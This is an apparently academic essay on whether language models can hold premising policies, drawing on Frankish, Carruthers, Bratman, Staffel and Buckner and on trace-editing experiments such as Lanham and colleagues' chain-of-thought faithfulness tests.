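### Whether folk psychology divides this way

Frankish presents his theory as a way of organizing folk psychology, our ordinary understanding of minds. Murphy doubts that this understanding divides neatly in two. He says he can feel his confidence in a claim drop as he hears evidence against it and recover as he thinks of a rebuttal, so conscious beliefs seem to come in degrees. We also attribute unconscious beliefs without qualification, as when we say that a man believes deep down that his father despised him. Features that Frankish puts in separate groups therefore appear to occur together. Toribio makes the same objection and thinks it is a mistake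 to pair conscious belief with flat-out belief and classical logic.

Frankish anticipated part of this. He writes in the book's introduction that he is not claiming that ordinary speakers draw his distinction, even tacitly, and that he suspects they mostly conflate the two kinds of belief. He offers a rational reconstruction, a framework that would make the best sense of how people talk. This answers the charge that he misreported ordinary usage. It is a weaker reply to Murphy's example of feeling his own confidence change, because the example concerns what happens in a mind, not how people describe it. Frankish could reply that Murphy is consciously accepting, flat-out, a series of claims about how likely something is. But then a flat-out conscious attitude can still carry information about degree, which makes the contrast between the levels less clear than the theory suggests.

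Requiring high confidence also makes superbeliefs subject to the paradox of the historian's preface, which mere acceptance avoids. Murphy reports that Frankish thinks we must live with the tension because our idea of rationality makes incompatible demands. Murphy asks why, in that case, we need anything beyond graded belief. A defender of Frankish can reply that graded belief alone leaves out reasoning from a premise, which people plainly do. This reply justifies including premising policies in the theory, but it gives no reason to call the confident ones a second kind of belief.

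Murphy and Toribio both object that Frankish leaves the relation between the levels underexplained. Murphy wonders why the two minds could not have largely separate neural bases, as some psychologists suppose, and notes that the book does not explain how a creature with only a basic mind acquires a supermind. Hutto questions Frankish's claim that readers may replace his account of the basic mind with any other they prefer. A premising policy requires basic beliefs about the policy and a basic desire to maintain it, so a basic mind could not support one if it were only a tangle of dispositions that we find it convenient to describe as beliefs and desires. Hutto thinks the basic mind may well be like this.

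Frankish can partly answer this objection by keeping Dennett's undemanding conception of belief. On that conception, someone believes that she has committed herself to p if crediting her with that belief reliably predicts what she does, even if nothing in her head explicitly represents it. Hutto would reply that we can usefully credit many things with beliefs, including some that are not believers in any serious sense. The disagreement affects how to look for a premising policy in an unfamiliar system. Followers of Dennett will look for behaviour that makes sense only if the system takes itself to be committed. On Hutto's reading of what Frankish needs, they would also have to find a representation of the commitment in the system.

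### Carruthers's objections

The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees with much of Frankish's description but draws different conclusions from it. Both think of System 2 reasoning as an intentional activity, like talking or counting. Carruthers has argued that if this is right, System 2 has no attitudes of its own, because the sentences a person runs through her head are actions rather than beliefs. The beliefs and desires that lead her to produce those sentences, and later to act on them, all belong to System 1.

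Frankish replied in *Dual systems and dual attitudes* that System 2 attitudes are virtual ones, partly realised in the attitudes of System 1. In computing, a virtual disk holds files, and someone can lose one, although the only physical disk belongs to the host machine. It would be odd to conclude that the files don't exist. Likewise, the man on the train has an attitude to the claim about the crackers if his basic attitudes make him reason from it in a stable way. The reply counts against inferring that there are no System 2 attitudes because they have no separate machinery, but it leaves open what sort of attitudes they are.

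Carruthers pressed that second point in 2025 in *Belief and Knowledge*, a summary of part of his book *Explaining our Actions*. He takes the case of a juror who weighs the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty. She thereby commits herself to thinking and acting in future on the assumption that he is. This commitment can affect her behaviour in two ways. She may be reminded of her intention to act on that assumption, and do so. Or she may remember having made up her mind, infer that she believes the defendant is guilty, and act accordingly because she wants to be consistent.

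Carruthers argues that neither route involves a belief that the defendant is guilty. The first involves an intention, which has the wrong direction of fit. An intention is supposed to make the world match it, whereas a belief is supposed to match the world and is defective if false. The second involves a belief about the juror herself, "I believe that he is guilty", which could be true even if the defendant were innocent.

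Frankish's theory can answer the complaint about content. He claims only that having the basic belief about the commitment amounts to having the belief that p, as having certain electrical charges in a chip amounts to having a file. He doesn't claim that the two beliefs are the same. The complaint about direction of fit is harder to answer. If the juror only intends to treat the defendant as guilty, she fulfils that intention by treating him that way, even if he is innocent. Ally's acceptance is exactly like this. A superbelief also requires high confidence that p, however, so the juror ought to give it up if new evidence clears the defendant. This requirement ties the policy to the truth in a way that a bare intention would not, which is a reason to count her state as more than an intention. Carruthers could still say that the tie comes from an ordinary basic belief that accompanies the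 intention.

Much of this is a dispute over what to call the state. Carruthers himself remarks that Frankish follows everyday usage in calling such states beliefs. Both agree that people commit themselves to relying on claims and that the commitment shapes what they do later, which matters more for the study of premises than the name does. If Carruthers is right, a premising policy is a kind of intention, so what philosophers know about intentions should apply to it. In *The will*, a companion piece, Carruthers takes up Bratman's observation that intentions tend to sustain themselves, closing off competing options and withstanding temptation to some degree. Carruthers explains this partly by the value people place on being steadfast. An intention is a "cold" state with no feeling attached, but when someone recalls it, the wish to be strong-willed can create a desire to carry it out.

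The two also disagree about self-knowledge. Carruthers holds that people learn what they think by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. Frankish (2009), in *How we know our conscious minds*, accepts this for unconscious thoughts but argues that we have introspective access to conscious ones. He also argues that such access needs no mental mechanism beyond those Carruthers already recognises.

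### Six conditions for a premising policy

The six conditions below for having a premising policy are this report's own reconstruction from the work of these philosophers, none of whom gives a checklist. The conditions are worded so that they can apply to a system that is not a person. In each, p is the claim in question.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Later steps rely on p | Cohen |
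| Status | The system treats p differently from what it supposes or quotes | Bratman, Dennett |
| Persistence | The reliance lasts across the policy's scope | Cohen, Bratman |
| Revision | The system drops p for reasons | Dennett, Frankish |
| Ownership | The system represents p as its own commitment | Frankish |
| Motivation | Keeping to the policy serves some goal | Frankish, Carruthers |

The requirement that a premise be used comes from Cohen's definition of acceptance, and it distinguishes a premise from one of Dennett's idle opinions. Frankish adds that the object of a commitment is a claim rather than a particular sentence, because people word their premises differently on different occasions. A model that relies on the premise that the van leaves at 15:30 should therefore reach the same arrival time when "half past three" replaces "15:30" in the trace. If the rewording changes the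 result, the model was responding to the wording rather than the claim.

The condition of status comes from Bratman's builder, who does more than suppose that costs will be high. Similarly, in Dennett's image of sorting sentences into true and false, a person who merely repeats a line from a newspaper has not yet sorted it. A trace may contain "suppose the van leaves at 16:30" or "the customer says it leaves at 16:30" alongside the model's own figure. The model should rely on its own figure in the final answer and treat the other two only as a supposition and a report.

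Cohen's word "policy" matters because a policy covers a range of occasions. This is also why the builder must use one figure for as long as he is planning. The policy has to persist only over that range. Forgetting the departure time after the task is over would not be a failure, but using a different time for the driver's shift would be.

A policy of using a premise should persist but remain open to revision. Toribio notes that Dennett, following de Sousa, connects assent with changing one's mind as well as making it up. Frankish requires confidence in a superbelief, so a person should give it up when they no longer have the evidence for it. The reasons for ending a non-doxastic acceptance may be practical, as when Ally stops because the trial has ended. In either case, the reason for dropping the claim has to bear on it. A model that stops using 15:30 as a premise because a message reports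 a delay meets this condition, but one that stops because the user sounds annoyed probably does not.

Ownership restates Frankish's claim that a superbelief consists in a basic belief about one's own commitment. It is the easiest of the six conditions to dispute. Paglieri, who thinks people can accept something without knowing that they do, would leave it out. But without it, nothing distinguishes a policy from a habit that produces the same behavior. Ownership also requires the system to tell its own commitments from claims it merely encounters. People can usually do this, but a system that reads its own output back as text may find it difficult.

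The last condition comes from the desire that keeps someone to a policy when something else would be easier or more attractive. The man with the crackers wants to keep to his commitments, and Carruthers's steadfast person values being steadfast. Frankish, who denies that language models put their sentences to any such use, ties these motives to the needs of living things. The condition here is weaker. It requires only some goal, which could be as modest as getting the delivery time right, but that goal has to explain why the system keeps to the premise. A model that aims at a correct answer, and would replace 15:30 with any other figure that led there more quickly, has a goal but no policy about the departure time.

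## Arguments for and against premising policies in language models

Keith Frankish presented his view of language models at a workshop in May 2023 and published it in 2024. He grants the models an enormous number of beliefs but only one desire, and concludes that they have the machinery of a supermind without the mind that should drive it. If he is right, the chatbots of that period had no premising policies. But his conclusion doesn't follow easily from his own definition of superbelief, and developers have since changed the systems that some of his premises describe.

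### The chat game

Frankish deliberately picks a standard that favours the models. What he calls deep theories of belief require internal states that represent the world and drive behaviour, while shallow theories require only the right dispositions, whatever produces them. He adopts Dennett's shallow account, on which a system has a belief if attributing it helps us predict what the system does, and adds that there must be no other practical way to make the same predictions. To test this, he asked ChatGPT about Balzac's marriage. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, that he was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should go there to see where he was married. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by crediting the model with a belief about where the wedding took place. On another trial it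 answered Paris, and he concedes that some outputs are too incoherent to interpret.

Desires are harder to attribute to a language model. Someone who tells you that your hat is on fire wants you to know it, and probably wants you to do something about it. Dennett's method credits a system with the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish sees no need that a language model could meet by informing or warning anyone. It doesn't sustain or reproduce itself, and it doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we can predict only if we suppose that it wants to play chess. Supposing that it also loves competition doesn't improve the predictions.

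Frankish proposes that a language model wants to play the chat game, in which a single player receives text from an unknown source and must reply with text that would count as cooperative in human conversation. He takes the rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction. On this account, ChatGPT produces the sentence about Berdychiv because it believes the sentence is a good move and wants to make good moves, and it isn't informing anyone when it does so.

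Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have many beliefs but almost no desires, and compares them to a penthouse without the lower floors. On his account, a person acts on premises with the help of a basic mind, whereas a language model only manipulates sentences. When it seems to reason explicitly, it is mimicking the human reasoning in its training data.

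### What would stop a model from having superbeliefs

Frankish attributes millions of basic beliefs to language models. Since a superbelief is only a basic belief about one's own commitment, he needs a reason to deny that models have this kind too.

Suppose a model writes that it will take the van's departure as 15:30, uses that time to work out both the arrival and the driver's shift, and states it when asked what it is assuming. The model has responded as it should if it had committed itself to 15:30, which is roughly what a shallow theory requires for belief. The earlier version of Frankish's theory also requires a desire to keep to the policy. But he allows that models can have instrumental desires that serve the chat game, and a player who must be truthful and clear has a reason not to contradict its own figures.

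His best defence is Dennett's principle of parsimony, which forbids us to attribute richer beliefs than prediction requires. Without it, beliefs are too easy to attribute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who says that we can interpret a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map as believing that the apartment has a certain layout. Adding that the Roomba believes it has committed itself to the map doesn't help us predict what it does. The same may hold for the model, since we can already predict the arrival time and the shift from the plain belief that the van leaves at 15:30.

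A system's beliefs don't fully explain its behavior when it reasons from a claim it doesn't believe. Suppose a timetable lists a 15:30 departure, but the driver is sometimes late, so a model plans a delivery around a 15:50 departure. When asked for its best guess of the departure time, the model says 15:30. A belief in either time would predict only one of these responses, so an interpreter also has to attribute to the model a policy for which time to use in the plan.

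Frankish considers a description of this kind. He allows that we could interpret a model's beliefs as beliefs about which sentences make good moves, and he suspects that this would pick out the same patterns as the ordinary interpretation. A belief that "15:50" is the right figure to use throughout the plan is then already very close to a belief about a premise. But it lacks the first person, because the model could treat 15:50 as the figure in force, as a chess player treats the rule about castling, without taking itself to have adopted it. Parsimony therefore gives Frankish grounds to resist only on the condition of ownership, and he would lose those grounds if a model distinguished figures it had adopted from figures it had merely received.

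The rest of Frankish's case depends on what models do with their sentences and why, and some of it has dated. ChatGPT's reply about Balzac ended the process, whereas a reasoning model goes on from its trace to an answer. With tools, a model's sentences can also guide its actions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe coding agents that break an objective into parts, write and debug code across many files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. These agents often list steps and then follow them. If one of them writes that the fault lies in the date parser and then rewrites the parser, its sentence has guided a change to a working program. That looks like the general's war game, which Frankish used to explain what he says people do with explicit reasoning and models don't.

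The claim that models want only to play the chat game is also out of date. Frankish argues that attributing a richer desire to them doesn't improve our predictions. But reasoning traces from models trained on outcomes can run to thousands of tokens, go back over settled points and address nobody, which breaks Grice's rules about quantity and clarity. A goal of getting the right answer predicts such checking better than a goal of being cooperative does. Frankish rejected one rival, the goal of predicting the next word, because an interpreter would have to attribute impossibly detailed beliefs about word sequences. The goal of solving the problem doesn't require such beliefs. He also can't object that models have no needs, because he attributes a desire to a chess computer, which has no needs either.

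But a model could have the goal of getting the answer right without using its written premises to reach that answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill remarks that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's first reasoning-model team, doubts in the same article that reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. Outcome training therefore weakens Frankish's argument about desire, but it does not show that models use their written premises to reach their answers.

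Two of his premises don't depend on when he was writing. Models still have no biological needs, and he thinks people choose their premises and goals in light of such needs. It isn't obvious why a task couldn't guide those choices instead. Goldstein and Levinstein count it against agents that their goals come from a user's instructions, but Ally's goal of winning an acquittal also comes with her job. Unlike the agents, though, she has her own reasons for taking the job.

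Frankish also asserts that models lack the non-explicit problem-solving capacities that explicit reasoning depends on. He offers little argument for this, and his own test counts against it. ChatGPT answered that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day without spelling out that a groom attends his own wedding, so something non-explicit supplied the connection. This seems to me his least secure premise, because crediting a system with millions of basic beliefs already grants it much of the non-explicit capacity he says it lacks.

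A model could meet the six conditions for a premising policy and still lack a superbelief in Frankish's sense, because Frankish describes superbeliefs as conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which criticises arguments that try to debunk the idea of minds in language models, advises more caution about attributing consciousness to models than about attributing beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, since a small change in a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest that each session might involve a different agent with its own attitudes, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied outputs. Instability between sessions is much less of a problem for acceptance than a change of figures halfway through a plan. A model that plans on 15:50 today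 and 15:30 tomorrow may have two policies, as Bratman's builder does for his budget and his bet.

### The "only text" argument

A different objection would apply even to a model with needs, desires and a body. It starts from conditioning:

1. The probabilities of each new token depend on all the text in the context.
2. That text includes suppositions, quotations and the user's words as well as the model's own assertions.
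3. So a claim can influence later text whether the model has accepted it, supposed it or quoted it.
4. A premising policy treats these cases differently, because it fixes when the claim is to be used, when it is to be withheld and when it is to be dropped.
5. So the influence of a written claim on later text does not show that the model has a policy of using it.

This argument is sound, and it refutes the simplest case for premising policies, which is that a model must be relying on "15:30" because the figure is in the text and later steps respond to it. It does not show that a model has no policies at all. A model that conditions on earlier text could treat a supposition and an assertion alike, but it could also treat them quite differently, since the word "suppose" is part of that text.

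*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) comes close to the stronger conclusion. It treats a language model as a Markov kernel, κ_θ(· | x), which gives the next-token probabilities for a context x and fixed parameters θ. Suppose that "sat" is the most probable continuation of "The cat" and that the software always picks the most probable token. The resulting sequence is then the same whether a user supplies "The cat" or "The cat sat", because κ_θ has no separate input for who wrote "sat".

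This bears directly on whether a model owns the claims in its trace. Chat software marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, so a claim in a user's message looks different from a claim in the trace. But if someone inserts "the van leaves at 15:30" into the trace, the context is identical to one in which the model wrote the sentence, and the model's later computation is the same. The model could at most notice that the line is unlike what it would write, whereas a woman who finds a forged line in her notebook may remember that she never wrote it.

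A label such as "suppose" doesn't prove that a model is only supposing something. If a model writes "suppose the van leaves at 16:30" and then uses 16:30 in its final answer, it was not supposing that time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that to understand an AI system we need to know its attitudes as well as the propositions it represents, because the same proposition can be a goal, a belief or a supposition, with very different results. Traces have the advantage of being written in sentences, which sometimes state the attitude. But Chalmers warns that traces are often inaccurate about the processes inside the model and probably leave out important attitudes.

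It is easy to overlook that a premising policy also involves withholding a premise where it doesn't apply. Ally uses her client's innocence as a premise when she addresses the jury, but not when she advises him privately about a plea. A model that plans on 15:50 should likewise leave that figure out of a forecast, even though it is still in the context and about the van. If the model used 15:50 to answer every question about the van, the figure would strongly influence its answers, but no policy would govern that influence.

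### Whether a stable pattern is enough

Dispositionalists, who identify mental states with tendencies to behave, can accept all this and reply that a policy is just a stable pattern of using, withholding and dropping a claim. Frankish himself compares basic beliefs to character traits, and people don't treat a trait like conscientiousness as something beyond what a conscientious person is disposed to do.

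Højer supplies a way to measure part of such a pattern. Let t be a change to the text that preserves its logic, such as a rewording. A model is approximately invariant under t if

V(κ_θ(· | x), κ_θ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number and V is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. He adds a measure for rules of inference. If y follows from x by some rule, the model respects the rule to the extent that κ_θ(y | x) is close to 1.

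Take some invented figures for the van. With "15:30" in the trace, the model answers yes with probability 0.97 and no with 0.03. With "half past three" the figures are 0.95 and 0.05, so the distance is

½ (|0.97 − 0.95| + |0.03 − 0.05|) = 0.02

If replacing the figure with "16:30" lowers the probability of yes to 0.04, the distance is 0.93. A policy requires small distances for changes that don't matter and large ones for changes that do. Højer thinks such measurements would show only how stable the function is, and that apparent logic in a model reflects regularities in its training data. A dispositionalist can agree that the pattern comes from the training data but deny that this makes it any less of a policy.

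The dispositional account risks making policies too common. In a spreadsheet, the arrival time and the driver's shift can both depend on a cell containing 15:30, and both change when someone edits it. Hypothetical cases can go on a second sheet without affecting the first. The spreadsheet therefore uses the value, retains it and even allows a kind of revision, but nobody thinks it has accepted anything. The dispositionalist should answer that someone decided in advance which cells depend on which, whereas a policy also covers relevant cases that nobody has listed. If a note arrives saying that the depot gates are frozen shut, the spreadsheet does nothing with it. Dennett's principle supports the same conclusion, because we can predict what the spreadsheet will do from its design without mentioning beliefs.

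An opponent may still object that a policy needs an agent who could have done otherwise. Cohen holds that acceptance is voluntary, and Ally could have turned down the case or chosen another defence. A different random draw might have made the model write 16:30, but that doesn't give the model control over what it writes. If Ally picked her premises by rolling dice, we would not say that she had chosen them. Developers can also turn the randomness off, and the same context will then always produce the same text.

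That kind of determinism cannot be the whole objection, since human brains may be deterministic too. The more useful reading is that an agent would have accepted something else if there had been good reason to. For acceptance, those reasons must include practical ones. A researcher could test whether they do by holding the evidence fixed and changing the stakes. A model might plan on a 15:30 departure if a late delivery would do no harm, but it should plan on 15:50 or later if a delay would spoil a batch of vaccine. Its best guess about the departure should stay at 15:30 in both cases.

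A model that behaved this way would be doing what Bratman's builder does. The opponent could ask for more, perhaps control that the model did not simply acquire in training. But people acquire their habits of explicit reasoning from others, as Frankish stresses when he calls the supermind a product of culturally transmitted habits. Requiring an agent who could have done otherwise therefore seems to add to the pattern that a policy requires, without showing that a policy is more than a pattern.

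### Taking a premise to support a conclusion

A policy of using p as a premise is a policy of drawing inferences from p, so a system that makes no inferences has no such policy. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it, though he denies that this requires thoughts about her own thoughts. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out this taking condition in *How LLMs Might Think*, alongside two less demanding accounts. The condition distinguishes inference from one thought merely triggering another, as the thought of Paris may bring France to mind. Boghossian connects taking with responsibility, since it is something a person does and can be criticised for doing badly. Someone who takes a poor premise to support a conclusion still meets the condition, so Gottlieb and colleagues infer that bad reasoning is still reasoning.

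Writing the word "so" in "so the van arrives at 17:30" isn't enough for a model to satisfy the condition. Adding a sentence that says a 15:30 departure and a two-hour drive support an arrival at 17:30 wouldn't help either. As Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895, if we turn the link between premises and conclusion into another premise, we need a new link from the longer list of premises to the conclusion. If a model takes a 15:30 departure to support a 17:30 arrival, this has to show in how it gets from one to the other.

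The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum describe a basic kind of inference with weaker requirements. As Gottlieb and colleagues explain, it needs thoughts with a sentence-like structure, a rule in the system's architecture that applies to that structure, and no other factor that causes the step. One such rule goes from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G". A system can have the rule and often fail to follow it because of what linguists call performance errors, so mistakes in a trace do not prove that the model isn't inferring. The model could still fail the condition on structure. Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 which suggest that networks of this type do not handle structure in the required way.

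Cameron Buckner's account is more permissive still. He treats inference as a refined form of association, in which an animal judges that a new situation resembles ones it has learned about. Some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that they can attack a giraffe without being kicked if it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. On Buckner's account, a lioness who recognises such a scene and attacks has made an inference. Language models would probably meet this standard easily. But the lioness has no standing commitment to a claim about giraffes, so the account loosens the requirements for making inferences, not those for having premising policies.

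Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. They judge whether a mental transition is associative by what can break it. If you vomit after eating lutefisk, the smell will nauseate you afterwards, even if you learn that someone had poisoned that particular dish. An association can be broken only by extinction, where one item keeps appearing without the other, or by counterconditioning, where one item acquires the opposite value. They argue that developers change models in these same ways. A toy model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously" until further training on Wikipedia extinguishes the link. Low ratings from human evaluators countercondition a model that calls questions stupid.

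Opponents argue that nothing a model reads in a conversation can become its reason for anything, even when a user offers it a reason. On their view, a consideration can be someone's reason only if she believes it, and a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which do not change during a conversation. The same argument applies to reasoning traces, because the weights also stay fixed while the model writes them.

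The last two steps of the argument each have a gap. Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for the claim about weights, but Chalmers places only dispositional beliefs there. Occurrent attitudes, including the judgements a system is currently making, would be in its activations, the temporary internal values that do change with every token. Goldstein and Levinstein draw the same distinction and conclude that a model can change its mind within a session, though it keeps nothing afterwards.

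The other gap matters more for acceptance. Ally doesn't believe her premise, but it guides what she says to the jury. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that the relation between a thinker and her reasons is probably no weaker than belief, which assumes that accepting a premise isn't enough to make it one of her reasons. Their argument shows at most that a model can't come to believe a premise by writing it down. The lasting part of a policy would then be the written sentence and a trained tendency to follow sentences of that kind, much as a forgetful person's resolution may depend on a note she keeps rereading.

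Their lutefisk test can also be applied to the van. If we add a sentence to the prompt saying that a closed road adds an hour, 15:30 should lead to 18:30 instead of 17:30, without any retraining. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the sentence changes the input but not the trained transition. But a person's way of adding up journey times doesn't change either when she hears about a detour.

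### Claims held in the middle of deliberation

Even if a model infers 17:30 from 15:30, it may not have settled on either. The philosopher Julia Staffel distinguishes terminal attitudes, which people form as conclusions of their reasoning, from transitional attitudes, which they form along the way. For example, a doctor who has read half of a patient's test results may strongly favour one diagnosis but not yet be ready to treat the patient. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* (2019), Staffel argues that credences and suspended judgements can be of either kind, but that outright beliefs are suitable only as terminal attitudes.

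She developed the distinction for human reasoners, but it fits much of what appears in traces. A model writes that the van arrives at 17:30, adds "wait", and checks whether the drive takes two hours. The model has put the arrival time forward as its answer so far, not just supposed it to see what would follow, but nothing yet commits the model to relying on it as an accepted premise. One could go further and hold that everything in a trace is transitional and only the final answer is terminal. Outcome training lends some support to this view, since a trace can contain any number of abandoned figures and still earn the reward.

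The view is hard to maintain for agents that act before they finish. An agent that deletes a file because it has concluded that nothing uses it has relied on that conclusion, whatever it writes afterwards. The view is also too sweeping for ordinary arithmetic. A model calculating an arrival time may hold its result provisionally while treating the departure time of 15:30, which it read from a timetable, as fixed. It then has a policy about the departure time and a transitional attitude to the arrival time. A vague doubt should be enough to make it recheck the arrival time, but it should reconsider the departure time only if it finds something that bears on that figure.

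Staffel's later work on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning, is useful for understanding revision. Staffel argues that when someone learns they may have made a mistake, but not what the right answer is, their conclusion loses its justification as a terminal attitude but can keep it as a transitional one. She calls this the unmooring view. A model that writes "let me double-check", suspends its use of 17:30, works the sum again and returns to the same figure has behaved as she recommends, so such an episode is not necessarily the failure of a policy. But a model may also write "let me double-check" without changing how it uses the figure, so the phrase alone does not show that the model has suspended it.

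### Inner speech as part of a larger system

These arguments all concern a language model on its own. Buckner argues in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that this is the wrong focus. Pure language models are "agent smoothies", he writes, blended from documents by millions of people with different outlooks. They have no stable goals and no memory that lasts between sessions. A chatbot may answer an insult angrily, but the anger disappears if you delete the insult from the prompt. He proposes treating the language model as one component of a larger system, where it plays the role that inner speech plays for a person.

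The proposal draws on a dispute in developmental psychology. Jean Piaget thought that young children talk to themselves because they have not yet learned to talk to others. Lev Vygotsky thought that such talk helps them solve problems and later becomes silent inner speech. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying her shoes uses the words to keep track of the sequence and focus on the next step. The rhyme helps because she can also see and handle the laces and wants to get her shoes on.

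Buckner's clearest example is Inner Monologue, a robot from Google. In a single shared text, a vision system describes the scene, a language model proposes goals and steps, and a detector reports whether each step succeeded. When asked to move coloured blocks into bowls of a different colour, the system writes a goal for each block, tries the first step, reads the detector's report and continues. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system so, the language model proposed finding a lighter one.

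Unlike a claim in an ordinary trace, a claim in this text can be checked against the world while the system is still relying on it. If the system has written that the yellow block is in the blue bowl but the block is on the floor, the detector can report the failure, and the next step can start from the correction. But the arrangement makes it harder to say what has accepted a claim. The vision system, the language model, the detector and the human operator all add sentences to the same text, so if anything has accepted that the block is in the bowl, it is the whole robot. The "only text" argument also applies here, because the language model still conditions on every sentence in the same way unless something marks differences in their standing.

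Buckner leaves open whether the marking requires separate mechanisms. He reports a debate about whether human inner speech can carry the right sort of content to coordinate the rest of the mind. The philosopher Wade Munroe argues that it can if suitable systems of attention and control regulate it, giving it a default standing in the person's thinking. Buckner suggests that an artificial system may likewise need further modules to play epistemic, executive and metacognitive roles before its inner speech counts as steps in reasoning.

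Tree of Thoughts, another of his examples, separates writing a step from deciding to rely on it. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player could start with 10 − 4 = 6, then take 13 − 9 = 4 and multiply the results. A language model proposes partial solutions, and an evaluation step rules out those that cannot reach 24. The system solved 74% of the problems when it could keep five partial solutions at each stage, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 alone. While it keeps all five, the system isn't committed to any of them, and Staffel's transitional attitudes describe this state well. The system comes to rely on a partial solution by selecting it, whatever its wording.

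Frankish and Buckner both think that language needs the support of other capacities. Frankish would start with social robots that have their own needs and goals, and add explicit reasoning last. Buckner would connect existing language models to other components, including some that generate goals. He describes agents by Cédric Colas and colleagues that set themselves tasks in a text-based kitchen, such as cooking two orange ingredients, and then planned how to carry them out. A premising policy needs only a goal that explains why the system keeps to its premise, and a self-set recipe could supply one even if, as Frankish would presumably say, nothing in the kitchen mattered to the agents. A reasoning model working alone has no separate detector or evaluator, so if anything marks its claims as fit to rely on, it must be the same network that writes them.

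## Experiments that change the words of a trace

Researchers often test how a reasoning model treats a claim in its trace by altering the claim and seeing what the model writes next. This would be very hard to do with a person, but a trace is text, so anyone who can run the model can stop it after any line, edit the line and have the model continue from there.

### The effect of a claim

Take a trace that contains the line "the van leaves at 15:30". A researcher stops the model after that line, lets it finish the task 100 times, and counts how often it answers yes, the van will reach the shop before 18:00. She then changes the line to 16:30 and lets the model finish another 100 times. The effect of the claim on an answer is

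effect = P(answer | trace with the claim) − P(answer | trace with a substitute)

In the invented example used earlier for Højer's distance, the chance of yes was 0.97 with 15:30 and 0.04 with 16:30. This gives an effect of 0.93, plus or minus about 0.05 from random sampling. When there are only two possible answers, the effect is Højer's distance with a sign that shows which answer the claim makes more likely.

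The substitute has to change what follows from the claim. If the researcher had written 15:45, which still gets the van there on time, the effect would have been about zero even for a model that used the figure in its sum.

Even with a good substitute, a small effect can have several causes. The model may have found the arrival time elsewhere and never used the departure time in the edited line. The trace may give the departure time three times, so editing one line leaves two intact. Or the model may have checked the edited time and corrected it. Suppose the prompt contains a timetable with the 15:30 departure. In 90 of the 100 edited runs, the model refers back to the timetable, returns to 15:30 and answers yes, and in the other ten it answers no. The effect is then only 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07. A model that ignored the line would also show an effect near zero, so the researcher would have to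 read the continuations to distinguish the two cases.

### What a large effect leaves open

An effect of 0.93 shows that the model uses the claim, in the sense that its answer depends on it, but this is not enough to establish a policy. The sentence "the answer is obviously yes" might have just as large an effect without giving the model anything to reason from. A supposition or a quotation can also influence later text, as noted in the "only text" argument.

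The researcher therefore needs to give the same figure a different status. She can put it in the user's message instead of the trace. She can also leave the model's own 15:30 in place, add a second figure that the trace only quotes or supposes, and measure the effect of changing the second figure. The numbers below describe two imaginary models.

| Where the altered figure stands | Effect in model A | Effect in model B |
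|---|---|---|
| The model's own assertion | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| The user's message | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| A customer's remark, quoted in the trace | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| A supposition in the trace | 0.82 | 0.04 |

Both models use their own claims. Model A also lets a passing supposition decide its final answer, whereas model B relies on its own figure and not on the other two, as the condition of status requires. The user's row should be read differently, because a user who states the departure time should normally be believed. A large effect in that row is not a fault, but it provides no evidence that the model treats its own claims differently from those it receives, so it is relevant to ownership.

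Model B could still lack a policy, because its reliance on the figure might not meet the conditions of persistence or revision. To test for a policy, the researcher would need a series of edits, followed by different questions and different new information. Published experiments cover parts of that series, mostly those that test use and revision.

### Cutting traces short and planting mistakes

Two of the basic designs date from before reasoning models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used both on a 175-billion-parameter assistant prompted to reason step by step. Its chains of reasoning averaged four sentences. In one test, the researchers cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and forced an answer. In the other, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.

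The chain's effect on the answer depended heavily on the task. On three sets of science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on AQuA, which consists of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The tasks ranked in almost the same order in tests that planted mistakes in the chain. The assistant got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any reasoning, so it had little need for the chain there.

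In one algebra problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the assistant multiplied 20% by 30% and got 6%, which was not among the five options. It chose 4.67%, although the correct option was slightly closer to 6%. The assistant clearly used the planted figure and did not revise it, even though the question still gave 24% and no option matched the result.

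On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chains of reasoning changed the assistant's answers fairly often but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not rise on any task, so extra room to compute was not enough to help this assistant. Paraphrasing the chains made little difference, which suggests that the assistant relied more on their content than on their exact wording.

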